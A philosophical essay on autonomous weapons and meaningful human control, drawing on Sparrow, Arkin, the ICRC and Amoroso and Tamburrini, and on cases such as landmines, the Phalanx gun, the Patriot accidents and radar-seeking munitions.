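Even the harm to civilians depends on how armies use mines. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), his reply to Jenkins and Purves, Sparrow points out that mines can protect a fixed installation in a marked area fenced to keep civilians out. He concludes that if some weapons are evil in themselves, it cannot be because they are impossible to use with discrimination. A fenced minefield would also come much closer to being traceable, especially if guards watched the fence and the army removed the mines when it left. The treaty prohibits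 this use too, so it is a precedent for banning a whole class of weapons because of what usually happens when armies have them, even if careful use is possible.

Mines kill civilians partly because nobody is there to see who is about to step on them. According to the ICRC, armies' lack of control over how long mines stayed active contributed to their indiscriminate effects and eventually to the ban. The ban therefore supports human control as a way to protect civilians, but it doesn't settle whether armies also owe that control to enemy combatants.

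Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the mine ban treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, a suspension Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. These decisions show how much governments will give up when they fear an invasion, but not that mines have become better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians or that their victims have less reason to complain.

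### Accepting that some older weapons fail

Defenders of the requirement could answer the charge that it proves too much by naming a difference between autonomous weapons and all accepted ones. Neither Sparrow nor Skerker and colleagues have found one that applies to the weapons armies have now, and Jenkins and Purves seem to be right on this point. Whether the user's reason covers the people who die is a real difference between attacks, but it does not separate old weapons from new ones. A cruise missile aimed at a depot can meet the requirement, while an unmarked minefield and the blind shelling of a crossroads cannot, and some autonomous weapons may meet it while others may not.

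The better answer is therefore that some older weapons, and some uses of others, also fail the test. Defenders of the requirement can easily accept this for mines, which most countries have already banned, and for the bombing of whole city districts, which few people would now defend. It is harder to accept for unobserved artillery fire, which armies may find difficult to give up, but a moral requirement is not absurd merely because armies have often broken it.

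Anyone who thinks a human must consider each victim individually has to reject much more of conventional warfare. That requirement would also rule out the barrage on the trenches and most ambushes, since the attackers know only that their targets are enemy soldiers. A pacifist could accept this, but he would then be objecting to war in general rather than to autonomous targeting.

Critics of the commander in the valley therefore need more than the objection that nobody chose the vehicle her munition struck, because nobody chose the individual soldiers in the trenches either. The stronger objection is that her reason for attacking no longer applied and she could not call off the attack.

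## Whether fewer deaths would justify giving up the human decision

The commander in the valley might tell her critics that any other way of stopping the vehicles would have killed more people. If that were true, civilians who had no say in the matter would die because of the requirement for a human decision. Defenders of autonomous weapons who argue this way can grant that something of value is lost when nobody decides on each attack, and claim that innocent lives matter more.

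### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the "ethical governor", starts from the harm that armies already do. He calls the present situation of innocent civilians in war "utterly and wholly unacceptable". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, partly because they are frightened, angry or too quick to judge.
2. Engineers can build machines that lack these weaknesses and have better senses than soldiers.
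3. In some missions, such machines would therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, even if they still made mistakes.
4. If so, armies may use them, and may even have a duty to.

Sparrow disagrees with Arkin about much else, but he finds the first step of Arkin's argument persuasive. He thinks Arkin's evidence about American troops in Iraq shows that soldiers are quite bad at behaving ethically in war.

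For the second step, Arkin points out that a machine has no need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may fire before he knows who is inside, because waiting could get him killed. A commander could let a machine wait until the car was beside it. Arkin also expects sensors that detect sounds, vibrations and objects behind walls. According to Sparrow, Arkin adds that machines need not share human cognitive biases and could combine information from many sources faster than humans can.

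Arkin (2016) suggests in a public lecture, *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant*, that these advantages could create a "moral imperative" to use the weapons. He compares this to the case Human Rights Watch has made for precision-guided bombs in cities. But he warns against deploying the weapons hastily and would allow them only in limited circumstances, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers, guarding a demilitarised zone or fighting a high-intensity war between states.

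Most of these advantages don't depend on removing the human decision. A drone pilot on another continent isn't afraid for his life either, and he can see images from better sensors on his screen. Software could warn him that he is about to hit a school, or block the launch. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous weapon and a person with the best available equipment and software, rather than a frightened soldier with a rifle.

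Sometimes no person is available to make the decision. Sparrow notes that remote control needs a lot of satellite capacity, that an enemy can jam the signal or destroy the satellites, and that submarines have to stay out of contact to avoid detection. In air combat, a pilot may have only seconds to combine information from several sources. The argument from fewer deaths applies best in situations like these, where insisting on a human decision might mean using a cruder weapon or giving up the attack.

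### Evidence about civilian harm

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) left open how far robots could match soldiers in following the laws of war. Jenkins and Purves (2016) thought it "quite likely" that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian casualties, citing the success of programs such as AlphaGo. But a Go player sees the whole board, and both sides agree on the rules and on who has won, while a weapon in a village has none of these advantages and faces an enemy trying to deceive it.

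Armies have since used much more AI in war. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions autonomous drones in Ukraine and the 2026 American air strikes on Iran, for which AI reportedly helped select targets. Press reports credited the software with letting the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, while other reports described civilian casualties.

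Neither example provides the comparison needed to test Arkin's argument. The reports about Iran concern software that helped people choose targets, so they provide little evidence about weapons that attack by themselves. The number of civilians killed also does not show how many would have died if analysts had worked without the software. A proper test would compare human-directed and autonomous attacks on similar targets in similar surroundings, using independent counts of the dead and including failed attacks.

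Arkin's argument also has the least evidence behind it in cities, where the most civilian lives could be saved. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons might outperform people in restricted settings such as anti-submarine warfare, but he doesn't expect them to be able to tell fighters from civilians in a city for the foreseeable future. Human-directed attacks on submarines already kill few civilians, so even a perfect machine could save few civilian lives there.

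### Better than soldiers, or perfect?

If good evidence showed that an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the average soldier, Sparrow would reply that the average soldier is arguably the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently killed two civilians for every ten enemy fighters couldn't defend himself by pointing out that his comrades usually killed three. Soldiers can avoid killing civilians deliberately or negligently, so others can reasonably demand that they never do it, even though few armies achieve this. According to Sparrow, someone who sends out a machine that will foreseeably break the rules must believe that only the number of civilian casualties matters.

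He is right about the soldier, but a commander choosing between a soldier and a machine is in a different position. A surgeon can't excuse a careless mistake by citing the hospital's average, but the director who assigns surgeons to patients should look at their death rates and would be to blame if she ignored them. The commander likewise has to choose between options that will both sometimes fail. The legal duty to take all feasible steps to spare civilians also gives her a reason to prefer the one that fails less often.

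Sparrow could answer that people can demand better conduct from a soldier, whereas a machine only has an error rate. Jenkins and Purves think this difference matters only if it leaves nobody responsible for the machine's mistakes, and that it may even count in favour of machines. Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser argue that soldiers often suffer "moral exploitation", because society gives them responsibility for killing when they are in a weak position to refuse it. Autonomous weapons could spare soldiers that burden, but only by passing it to the commander.

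### Three civilian deaths or one

An enemy rocket launcher in a village of 300 people is about to fire on a commander's troops. She can send a helicopter crew, who will decide on the spot whether to attack, or a munition that searches the village for launchers of that type and attacks by itself. Either would destroy the launcher and kill the four soldiers operating it. Her staff estimate that the helicopter attack would kill three civilians on average, because the crew must fire from far away, and that the munition would kill one. Both attacks would be lawful, and she has no better option.

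Someone who counts only deaths will choose the munition, and would still choose it if its estimate were 2.9 deaths. But the estimates may be unreliable. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the software fails in villages like this one and kills fifteen people. The average for the munition is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 deaths, more than for the helicopter.

Which option kills fewer civilians may also change when a government decides whether its army should have such weapons at all. A hundred helicopter attacks would kill about 300 civilians. If the munitions were so cheap and convenient that the army carried out four hundred attacks instead, about 400 civilians would die, even though each attack killed fewer. So someone who cares only about the number of deaths could want the commander to use the munition today and still support a treaty against it.

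An absolute prohibition rules out the munition however many lives it would save. The commander may send the helicopter or call off the attack. If she sends the helicopter, two more villagers will die on average so that a human can decide to kill four soldiers who would have died anyway.

Absolutists can point out that morality sometimes forbids an act that would save lives. Many people think it wrong to torture a prisoner even if torture would save two lives. But a prisoner keeps his right not to be tortured, whereas the soldiers at the launcher are lawful targets, and the munition would kill them no more painfully than the helicopter would. To support an absolute prohibition, the wrong done to them would have to be about as grave as torture, though it consists only in how they were selected. The arguments from mercy, choice and respect don't seem to show a wrong that serious, and Leveringhaus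 doesn't treat his own argument as absolute.

On a third view, the loss of the human decision is a weighty reason against the munition, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose the commander considers this loss as bad as *w* civilian deaths. She should then choose the munition if 1 + *w* is less than 3, which means *w* is less than 2. Nobody can measure *w*, and some philosophers would deny that the two losses can be compared on a single scale. Still, if she sends the helicopter, she is committed to the view that a human decision about four soldiers is worth at least two villagers' lives. If the munition would save only a tenth of a life on average, she should send the helicopter for any *w* above 0.1.

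The weight of the loss also depends on how much of the human decision she gives up. If she knows the launcher is there and the munition will search one village for ten minutes, she loses mainly the crew's chance to hold their fire. If the munition will search a whole province for a week, she gives up far more, and the munition would have to save many more lives to make up for the loss. The view that the loss is a weighty but not decisive reason is the most plausible of the three, because it can explain why both the villagers and the soldiers have a claim on her.

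### The villagers' side

Sparrow thinks Arkin's argument depends on consequentialism, the view that only results determine what is right. But some defenders of the weapons reject that view. *Just War and Robots' Killings*, a 2016 philosophy paper, argues that robots may kill even if adding up people's welfare doesn't settle what is permissible in war.

One argument of this kind starts from each villager's risk instead of the total. With the helicopter, each of the 300 villagers has on average a 1 in 100 chance of dying, and with the munition a 1 in 300 chance. If the risk is spread evenly, every villager is safer with the munition, and nobody has to sacrifice one person's life for another's.

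This argument fails if the risk is not spread evenly. Perhaps the munition's mistakes almost always involve tractors, which its sensors confuse with launchers, and only five people in the village drive one. Each of those five then has about a one in five chance of being killed, far worse than with the helicopter, and can fairly object that the others are made safer by putting him in more danger. So the commander needs to know whom the weapon is likely to kill by mistake, as well as the average risk.

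Another argument relies on civilians' preferences instead of total deaths. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's argument that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on Al Qaeda to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. If civilians would choose autonomous weapons for the same reason, critics who claim to speak for them seem to be ignoring their wishes.

Sparrow calls the argument that civilians would prefer the machines a red herring. The civilians may have done nothing to bring about the war, and may even have voted against the government that started it. A foreign army in effect tells them to accept the risk from its machines or face a greater risk from its soldiers. They may rationally prefer the machines, but a choice made under such a threat can't justify the attack.

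This is a good objection to treating their answer as consent, but their preference may still matter. If kidnappers let a hostage choose between a sober guard and a drunk one, her choice doesn't excuse the kidnapping, but they would wrong her further if she asked for the sober one and they gave her the drunk one. Civilians' preferences can likewise give an army a reason to use one weapon rather than another without making the attack itself permissible. But if being killed without a human decision wrongs an enemy soldier, the villagers can't waive his complaint for him.

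Jenkins and Purves use the idea of respect against the critics. They argue that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and autonomous weapons would be likely to kill fewer civilians, then using the weapons is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. This claim is modest, since they don't argue that respect requires the weapons. But the rocket launcher example suggests a stronger claim. If the commander sends the helicopter, she may have to tell a mother in the village that she chose the more dangerous attack so that a human being could decide to kill the enemy. The mother could reasonably feel that the commander had placed little value on her child's life.

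A follower of Nagel can reply that his principle covers what people do to others *intentionally*. The commander means to kill the soldiers but only foresees that villagers may die, so she owes the soldiers a kind of acknowledgement that she doesn't owe the villagers. This may be true, but people also owe respect to those they endanger without meaning to harm them, which is why a driver slows down near a school. Respect therefore gives the commander reasons on both sides, and it isn't enough by itself to show that she should send the helicopter.

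### What surveys can show

Surveys might help show whether people object to the lack of a human decision or to the deaths they expect autonomous weapons to cause. In a 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch, about 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons. Two-thirds of these opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That sounds like an objection to the lack of a human decision, but they weren't asked whether they would change their minds if the weapons saved lives.

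Ilse Verdiesen's 2017 survey of the American public and Dutch defence staff came closer to testing this, because both kinds of drone produced the same results. Such a comparison can show that people dislike the process, but not how many lives they would give up to avoid it.

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). One was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also said, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The average answers were:

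| Country | Autonomous system is appropriate | Machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. This was so even though people everywhere strongly agreed that machines should never decide. Some may have thought that whoever switched on a defence system still controlled it, or pictured it destroying vehicles rather than people. The ratings may also be somewhat too high, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely not to rate any of the six uses.

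This survey doesn't separate process from outcome either, since Jungherr and colleagues didn't vary how many people the system would kill. They cite Horowitz and Maxey, who found that some people oppose autonomous weapons on principle while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well. A better experiment would describe the two attacks on the village and vary the number of civilian deaths to find the point at which people switch from the helicopter to the munition.

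Even that experiment would reveal only what people think. Their reasons also matter, because some influences on their answers have little to do with the ethics of killing. In the 2026 survey, approval of the autonomous system was about four times as strongly associated with the belief that AI is generally beneficial as with moral opposition to autonomous weapons. The questions about benefits included whether AI would help the economy grow and help political parties communicate with voters, neither of which has any bearing on whether a man at a rocket launcher is wronged by the way he dies.

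Public attitudes matter to a government that needs consent for its policies, and they would matter more if respect depended largely on convention. But none of the nine countries surveyed was an active war zone, and Ukraine was not included. Villagers beside a rocket launcher might answer differently from an online panel, and the soldiers operating it might disagree with the villagers. The commander could not determine whose claim was stronger by counting their answers.

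## How tight limits on target, place and time can keep the human link

How much of the targeting decision a user hands over to an autonomous weapon depends on what she settles before activating it. Some defenders of these weapons therefore support only limited autonomous targeting, which combines a narrow target profile, a small operating window and a simple environment. They claim that a user who keeps within these limits can answer for each strike almost as well as someone who picks the target herself.

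### The argument from restricted domains

One of the best arguments for limited autonomous targeting comes from an opponent of the weapons. Sparrow wants a treaty against them, but he thinks the case for allowing them in certain restricted domains is stronger than other critics admit. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How hard it is to tell a military object from a civilian one depends on how different the two appear to the weapon's sensors.
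2. How hard it is to avoid harming civilians depends on how many legitimate and illegitimate targets are in the area.
3. In some kinds of combat, military objects are distinctive and civilians are rare.
4. So an autonomous weapon might distinguish reliably between targets there, even if it would fail in a city.

Submarine warfare fits the third step because there are few civilian targets under water. Sparrow adds air-to-air combat, attacks on enemy artillery and attacks on air defences. Tanks and self-propelled guns also differ from cars and lorries in shape, heat signature and radar signature. Warships differ from merchant ships in the same ways, but less so.

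But a military object is not always a legitimate target. Sparrow gives the examples of old tanks in playgrounds and foreign warships passing through enemy waters. He proposes a "kill box", a marked area outside which the weapon may not attack. If the fighting takes place in a separate area in the air, in space or under water, and winning there would serve an important military aim, it might be possible to guarantee that destroying *any* military object in the box would be justified. Sparrow thinks this could also work on land if civilians have had enough warning to leave, though he calls that more controversial. It should be more controversial, because the law still protects civilians who stay behind, and the old and the sick are the least able to leave.

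Sparrow uses this guarantee to show that the weapons can obey the laws of war, but it also helps answer the objection that nobody decided on a particular death. If a user has a good reason to destroy every military object in the box, her reason applies to whichever one the weapon strikes, even if she does not know in advance which one it will be.

The guarantee doesn't cover people who are *hors de combat*. A warship with a hole below the waterline may need its whole crew to stay afloat, yet it can look the same on radar as one that is about to fire. Some writers have proposed beacons that forces could switch on to signal surrender. Sparrow finds this more practical for ships and vehicles than for individual soldiers, but a badly wounded crew may be unable to switch one on. Limiting the weapon to a smaller area does not make a crippled ship easier to recognise. Launching the weapon before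 any fighting starts in the area may help, since few crews will be wounded by then.

Submarine warfare also shows that the limits can conflict. The underwater domain has the fewest civilians, but a user there has little chance to stop a weapon once she has activated it. The ICRC says there is a strong case for constant supervision with the power to deactivate a weapon, but that this could make autonomous weapons less useful under water, where constant communication is often impossible.

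### What each limit contributes

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and a Stockholm peace research institute, recommends three kinds of control. Controls on the weapon include limits on its targets and on where and how long it operates. Controls on the environment include keeping civilians out for the duration of an operation. The third kind covers how people supervise the weapon and intervene.

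These controls can be matched to the four conditions for traceability, which concern how well the user understands the weapon, her reason for attacking, whether that reason still holds, and whether she can stop the attack.

- A narrow target profile mainly helps the user to have a reason that covers every target. "Any vehicle" includes ambulances, whereas "this type of tank" includes little that she would not want to destroy.
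- A small area helps her to understand what the weapon will attack, because she can find out what is there before she launches it. Nobody can survey a whole province in this way.
- A short duration makes it more likely that her reason still holds. The commander in the valley launched her munition for forty minutes, and the enemy turned back after twenty. If she had set a window of ten minutes, it would have closed before the retreat began.
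- A simple environment also helps her to understand what the weapon will attack, since fewer things can match the profile by accident. In an empty desert, a large hot object on tracks is probably a tank.
- Supervision lets her stop an attack when her reason lapses, provided she learns of the change in time.

The longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that something will happen that would change the user's mind. As a rough illustration, suppose such events happen in a certain area at random times, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is about 1.7 per cent for a ten-minute flight and over 99 per cent for a munition that circles for two days. If the area were twice as large and just as busy, such events would happen about twice as often, so a user who wants a larger area needs a shorter window to keep the same level of confidence.

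The weapon's user has to apply these limits herself, at the time of the attack. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an essay by the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control when the weapon is used. For example, an engineer can limit the weapon's flight time to an hour, but only the user can find out that a refugee convoy will reach the area in thirty minutes.

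### A ship's last defence against missiles

Many warships carry an automatic gun, such as the American Phalanx, that shoots down missiles at close range. When the crew switches it to automatic mode, its radar tracks approaching objects and measures their speed and course. If an object is coming in fast enough and is about to hit the ship, the gun fires until the threat is gone. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so the crew has no time to discuss whether to shoot.

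The captain knows what kind of object will trigger the gun, but not when one will come or from which direction. She intends to destroy whatever is about to hit her ship. She can switch the gun off when a friendly helicopter is due to land, but she probably cannot cancel a particular burst of fire.

The captain's general intention works well here because what triggers the gun is so closely connected to her reason for using it. She wants to destroy objects that are about to hit the ship, and the gun fires at those objects. In the valley, the commander wanted to stop an advance, but a vehicle's shape and heat triggered the munition whether or not the vehicle was advancing. The close connection also lets the gun stay on for days without much loss of traceability, because the captain's reason for shooting down an incoming missile does not expire as the commander's did.

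The Phalanx gun also normally kills no one, since the missiles it shoots down have nobody inside. Sparrow calls it automatic rather than autonomous, because he reserves "autonomous" for systems complex enough that their targets remain uncertain even when the systems work perfectly. On the broader definition it is autonomous, and it may be the clearest case of an autonomous weapon that few people object to.

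The ICRC reports a common suggestion that defensive weapons like this are more acceptable than weapons that search for targets, and the reply that armies may later use a "defensive" weapon to attack. The better distinction is how closely what triggers the weapon matches the user's reason for using force. A gun that shot at anyone who approached a border fence would be defensive, but it would fire at refugees as well as soldiers.

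### The Patriot accidents

The ship's gun shows that a weapon can be acceptable even though its operators have almost no time to intervene. Two accidents in 2003 show the danger when an army relies on operators to catch such a system's mistakes.

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A British military inquiry into the first accident found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

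In the Tornado case, the operators did more than supervise, since they decided to fire. But they had one minute, no independent way to discover in that time that the computer was wrong, and they believed that a missile was coming straight at them. Their decision therefore added little to the computer's classification. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, call the Patriot accidents a tragic example of automation bias. That may be part of the explanation, but even a sceptical crew would have had little evidence that the computer was wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, also blamed poor training. He warned that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

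A target profile that rarely makes mistakes can still be dangerous in a crowded sky. Suppose friendly aircraft fly past the batteries 30,000 times and the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a missile. If the enemy also fires twelve real missiles and the software recognises them all, the crews will get fifteen warnings, three of them about friends. One warning in five will then be false, although the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time about friendly aircraft. The same software on a lone ship with no friendly aircraft nearby would produce almost no warnings of this kind. (The numbers are invented, but coalition aircraft really did vastly outnumber Iraqi missiles in 2003.)

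The accidents suggest that supervision cannot make up for a poor target profile or a crowded environment when events move too fast for people to check them. If a weapon has to respond in seconds, its other limits must be tight enough to make it acceptable without supervision. Otherwise, its designers should slow it down. Defina recommends slowing weapons down where possible, so that people use autonomous systems at human speed.

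### A munition that homes in on radar

Suppose an officer plans to send rescue helicopters across a strip of desert, and the enemy has mobile air-defence batteries somewhere nearby. She has a loitering munition that detects radar emissions. Before launch, she loads the signature of the radar that guides the enemy's missiles and limits the munition to an area of ten kilometres by ten and to the twenty minutes in which the helicopters will cross. The munition circles over the strip. If an enemy crew switches on a radar of that type, the munition matches the signal to the stored signature, flies towards the source and explodes.

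The officer knows which type of radar will trigger the munition, but not whether one is there or where it is. She intends to destroy any such radar that could guide a missile at the helicopters. If the munition has a radio link, she can call it off when the helicopters turn back. Without a link, she can't stop it after launch, and for up to twenty minutes it may kill a radar crew who no longer threaten anyone.

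With a link, this attack comes close to meeting all four conditions. The trigger is again closely connected to the reason, since a radar of this type switched on in that strip is probably looking for something to shoot at. An abandoned or wrecked radar emits no signal, so the munition will not attack it. This partly avoids Sparrow's problem with crippled ships, though a crew might decide to surrender while its radar is still on.

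The same type of munition can also be much harder to justify. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, and nobody has to intervene after launch. In that time, an enemy crew could drive their radar from the desert into hospital grounds. The radar would emit the same signal there, and a sensor that detects only radar emissions cannot detect patients. An officer who launches the munition over a city for nine hours cannot know what will be beside the radar when the munition explodes, and her reason for destroying the radar may not be strong enough to justify the harm to people nearby.

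The two uses involve the same type of target and perhaps even the same software, but they differ in how much the officer can know at launch about every attack that might follow. A government that wants to protect the human link therefore has to regulate how its forces use a weapon, as well as decide whether to approve it.

### A drone that a human points at one vehicle

Many news reports call some of the drones developed during the war in Ukraine autonomous, although a human picks the target. A pilot wearing video goggles flies a small drone with an explosive charge towards the front. She sees an armoured vehicle on her screen and marks it. Enemy jamming or a hill then cuts the radio link, as often happens close to the target. Software on the drone keeps the marked vehicle centred in the camera image and steers the drone into it.

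Ukrainian forces were using drones with this kind of guidance by 2025. In March of that year, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The military advantage is large even though the software doesn't choose anything.

The pilot knows which vehicle the drone will attack and what it was doing when she marked it. She intends to destroy that specific vehicle. She can steer the drone away until the link fails, and after that she can do nothing. But if the drone has 500 metres left to fly at 25 metres per second, it will arrive in twenty seconds. The crew could wave a white flag in that time, but they could also do so while an anti-tank missile is in flight.

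This drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, which excludes weapons that only hold their aim on a target a person has picked. Amoroso and Tamburrini place similar missiles, which lock on to a target before launch and then follow it, at their highest level of human control.

Even when the pilot intends to strike a specific target, the software can follow the wrong one. If the marked vehicle drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the software may start to follow the tractor, and the drone would then kill people the pilot didn't mean to kill. A cautious designer could make the drone fly into the ground when it loses its target. If the designer instead made it look for another vehicle of the same type, it would become an autonomous weapon, perhaps through a software update that the pilot barely noticed. How much of the human link survived would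 depend on how far and how long the drone searched.

### Different levels of control for different uses

The ship's gun, the radar-seeking munition and the guided drone leave the user with very different kinds of control. Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher, think any rule that demands the same control over every weapon will be too strict or too lax. They object to a Dutch proposal under which commanders would keep control mainly by planning the attack. Planning might be enough for an attack on a bunker at a known location, but not for a munition that searches for new targets among civilians. But a rule that required a human to choose every target would ban rocket defences that hardly anyone opposes.

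They want human control to do three things in every case. A human must be able to prevent the harm that a malfunction would cause, someone must be accountable if the attack breaks the law, and a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives. To work out how much control this requires, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
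2. Software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, but a human must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort the attack.
5. Software selects and attacks targets to meet goals that humans set beforehand, without further human involvement.

The first two levels would be the default. Governments could allow less control only by agreeing on specific exceptions, written as "if-then" rules. Each rule would set the level of control based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, governments might agree that if a weapon only defends an occupied site against incoming rockets, then a human may supervise it at level 4.

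Level 3 could be enough for targets that planners have already identified, because the operator only needs to check that nothing important has changed. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require at least level 3 for attacks on people in simple settings such as deserts and the high seas, so that a human can check whether anyone is *hors de combat*. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering or learning, are reasons to choose level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so strict that decisions are "entirely and reliably traceable to human operators".

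Their model classifies all three systems plausibly. The guided drone is at level 1, and the ship's gun qualifies for the exception at level 4. The radar-seeking munition without a link is at level 5 and also loiters, so they would probably reject it even for the twenty-minute rescue, unless they thought the window was strict enough. The four conditions for traceability lead to a similar result, because the officer could not stop the attack if the helicopters turned back.

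But the ship's gun is acceptable mainly because of its target and surroundings, which belong in the "if" part of the rule. The label "level 4" may give a false impression here, since a captain who has five seconds does not really supervise each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit in a footnote that such defences may need special rules, and suggest a display that uses colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. This could help a crew notice that the system is making mistakes and switch it off, but it could not help them cancel a shot they have no time to consider.

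Amoroso and Tamburrini's hardest case is Brimstone, a British missile that can search a kill box for targets. They contrast it with a salvo of missiles that an operator fires at a particular line of tanks. Those missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, and in that sense they select their own targets. But the operator has chosen the whole line, so Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the attack as level 1. They think there is a "missing link" between the human and the choice of target when Brimstone searches a box. They still call this a borderline case, because the missile cannot loiter and firing it would be a waste unless the operator believed there were targets in the box.

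The difference may be smaller than they suggest. If the operator has just seen six tanks enter an empty field and draws the box around that field, she has chosen those six tanks as surely as if she had pointed at them. If she draws it around a wood where she only suspects there are tanks, she has chosen a category, and the weapon will attack whatever fits it. So whether a link is missing depends on what she knows about the box, not on the missile searching it.

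An early version of the Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, which did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007, the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a human could direct with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as evidence that the autonomous mode is controversial even among its users. But the episode supports their more general claim at least as well. In Afghanistan, the enemy had few armoured vehicles and lived among civilians, so a missile designed to find columns of tanks was poorly suited to the environment. An air force could consistently reject it there and accept it against an armoured division in open country.

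### Is a general intention still too little?

Some critics will reply that even the tightest limits don't solve the basic problem, because the user of an autonomous weapon still has only a general intention and never decides to destroy the particular thing that the weapon hits.

This is true, but the difference between a general and a specific intention matters less as the limits get tighter. Suppose the officer knows from a reconnaissance photograph that there is exactly one enemy radar in the strip of desert, and that no other could get there within twenty minutes. Her instruction for the munition to attack "any radar of this type" is still general, but she knows which radar that is and has decided to destroy it. A gunner who fires at the same radar's coordinates has a specific intention, yet he knows no more about the radar than she does.

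If there might be two or three radars, the officer no longer knows which one the munition will strike, but she may still control the outcome that matters. In "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposes that a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order. On this account, the officer controls whether the munition destroys a radar that threatens the helicopters, though not whether it hits the northern or the southern one. If her reason for attacking applies equally to both radars, it is hard to see why the crew of the northern one would have a stronger complaint than if she had chosen that radar specifically.

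They might still have some complaint. A gunner with an observer could have learned that the northern crew were climbing out with their hands up, while the officer relied on the short window to make such a surrender unlikely. She also gave up the chance that something she saw would move her to mercy. These losses are real, but they are small when the window lasts minutes and someone can call off the attack, and armies already accept them when they use artillery.

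A more practical worry is that armies may observe tight limits only on paper. Suppose a headquarters launches a fresh munition into the same area every ten minutes for a week, and a tired lieutenant approves each launch by pressing a key. Each window is short, but together they cover the whole week. If the lieutenant checks before each launch that the area is still free of civilians and that there is still a reason to attack, he makes about a thousand separate judgements. If he checks nothing, the effect is the same as launching one munition for the whole week.

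## Why complex autonomy, open battlefields and long operation weaken the human link

The tired lieutenant who launches a new munition every ten minutes can at least check the area each time. Suppose his army buys a fleet of armed drones that can stay in the air for two days and exchange data with each other. A commander gives the fleet a single order to destroy enemy tanks anywhere in a province. On the second afternoon, the drones may be attacking tanks that arrived after she gave the order, on roads she has never looked at.

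Complex autonomy means that the user cannot tell what a weapon will attack, even when it works as its designers intended. Her uncertainty comes from the software, the disorder of the surroundings, the size of the area and the length of the operation. These causes usually occur together, but each weakens the link between her reasons and the deaths the weapon causes in a different way, so a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

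### Software that keeps learning

Developers can train a machine-learning system and freeze it before use, or they can let it keep learning in the field. If they freeze it, the commander's staff can test it on thousands of images and record how often it is wrong, even if they don't know how the software turns an image into a match. The ICRC points out that such testing gets harder the more things a system can do and the more complicated its inputs are, but the results still describe the system the commander will use.

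If a system keeps learning while in use, its test results soon stop being a reliable description of how it behaves. Suppose the drones' software treats a large explosion as a sign of success, because tanks full of ammunition explode violently. After a day of strikes, it might give more weight to any feature associated with large explosions, including several that civilian fuel tankers have. Its targeting would then have changed without a new order from the commander or any malfunction. The ICRC calls such systems inherently unpredictable and concludes that using one to select targets would in effect sever the link between human intent and outcome.

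It would also stop the commander from taking a calculated risk. An artillery officer who knows how widely her shells scatter can keep the target area well away from a village. But if software changes from one day to the next, nobody can say how likely it is to make a harmful mistake, so the commander can't make a similar allowance.

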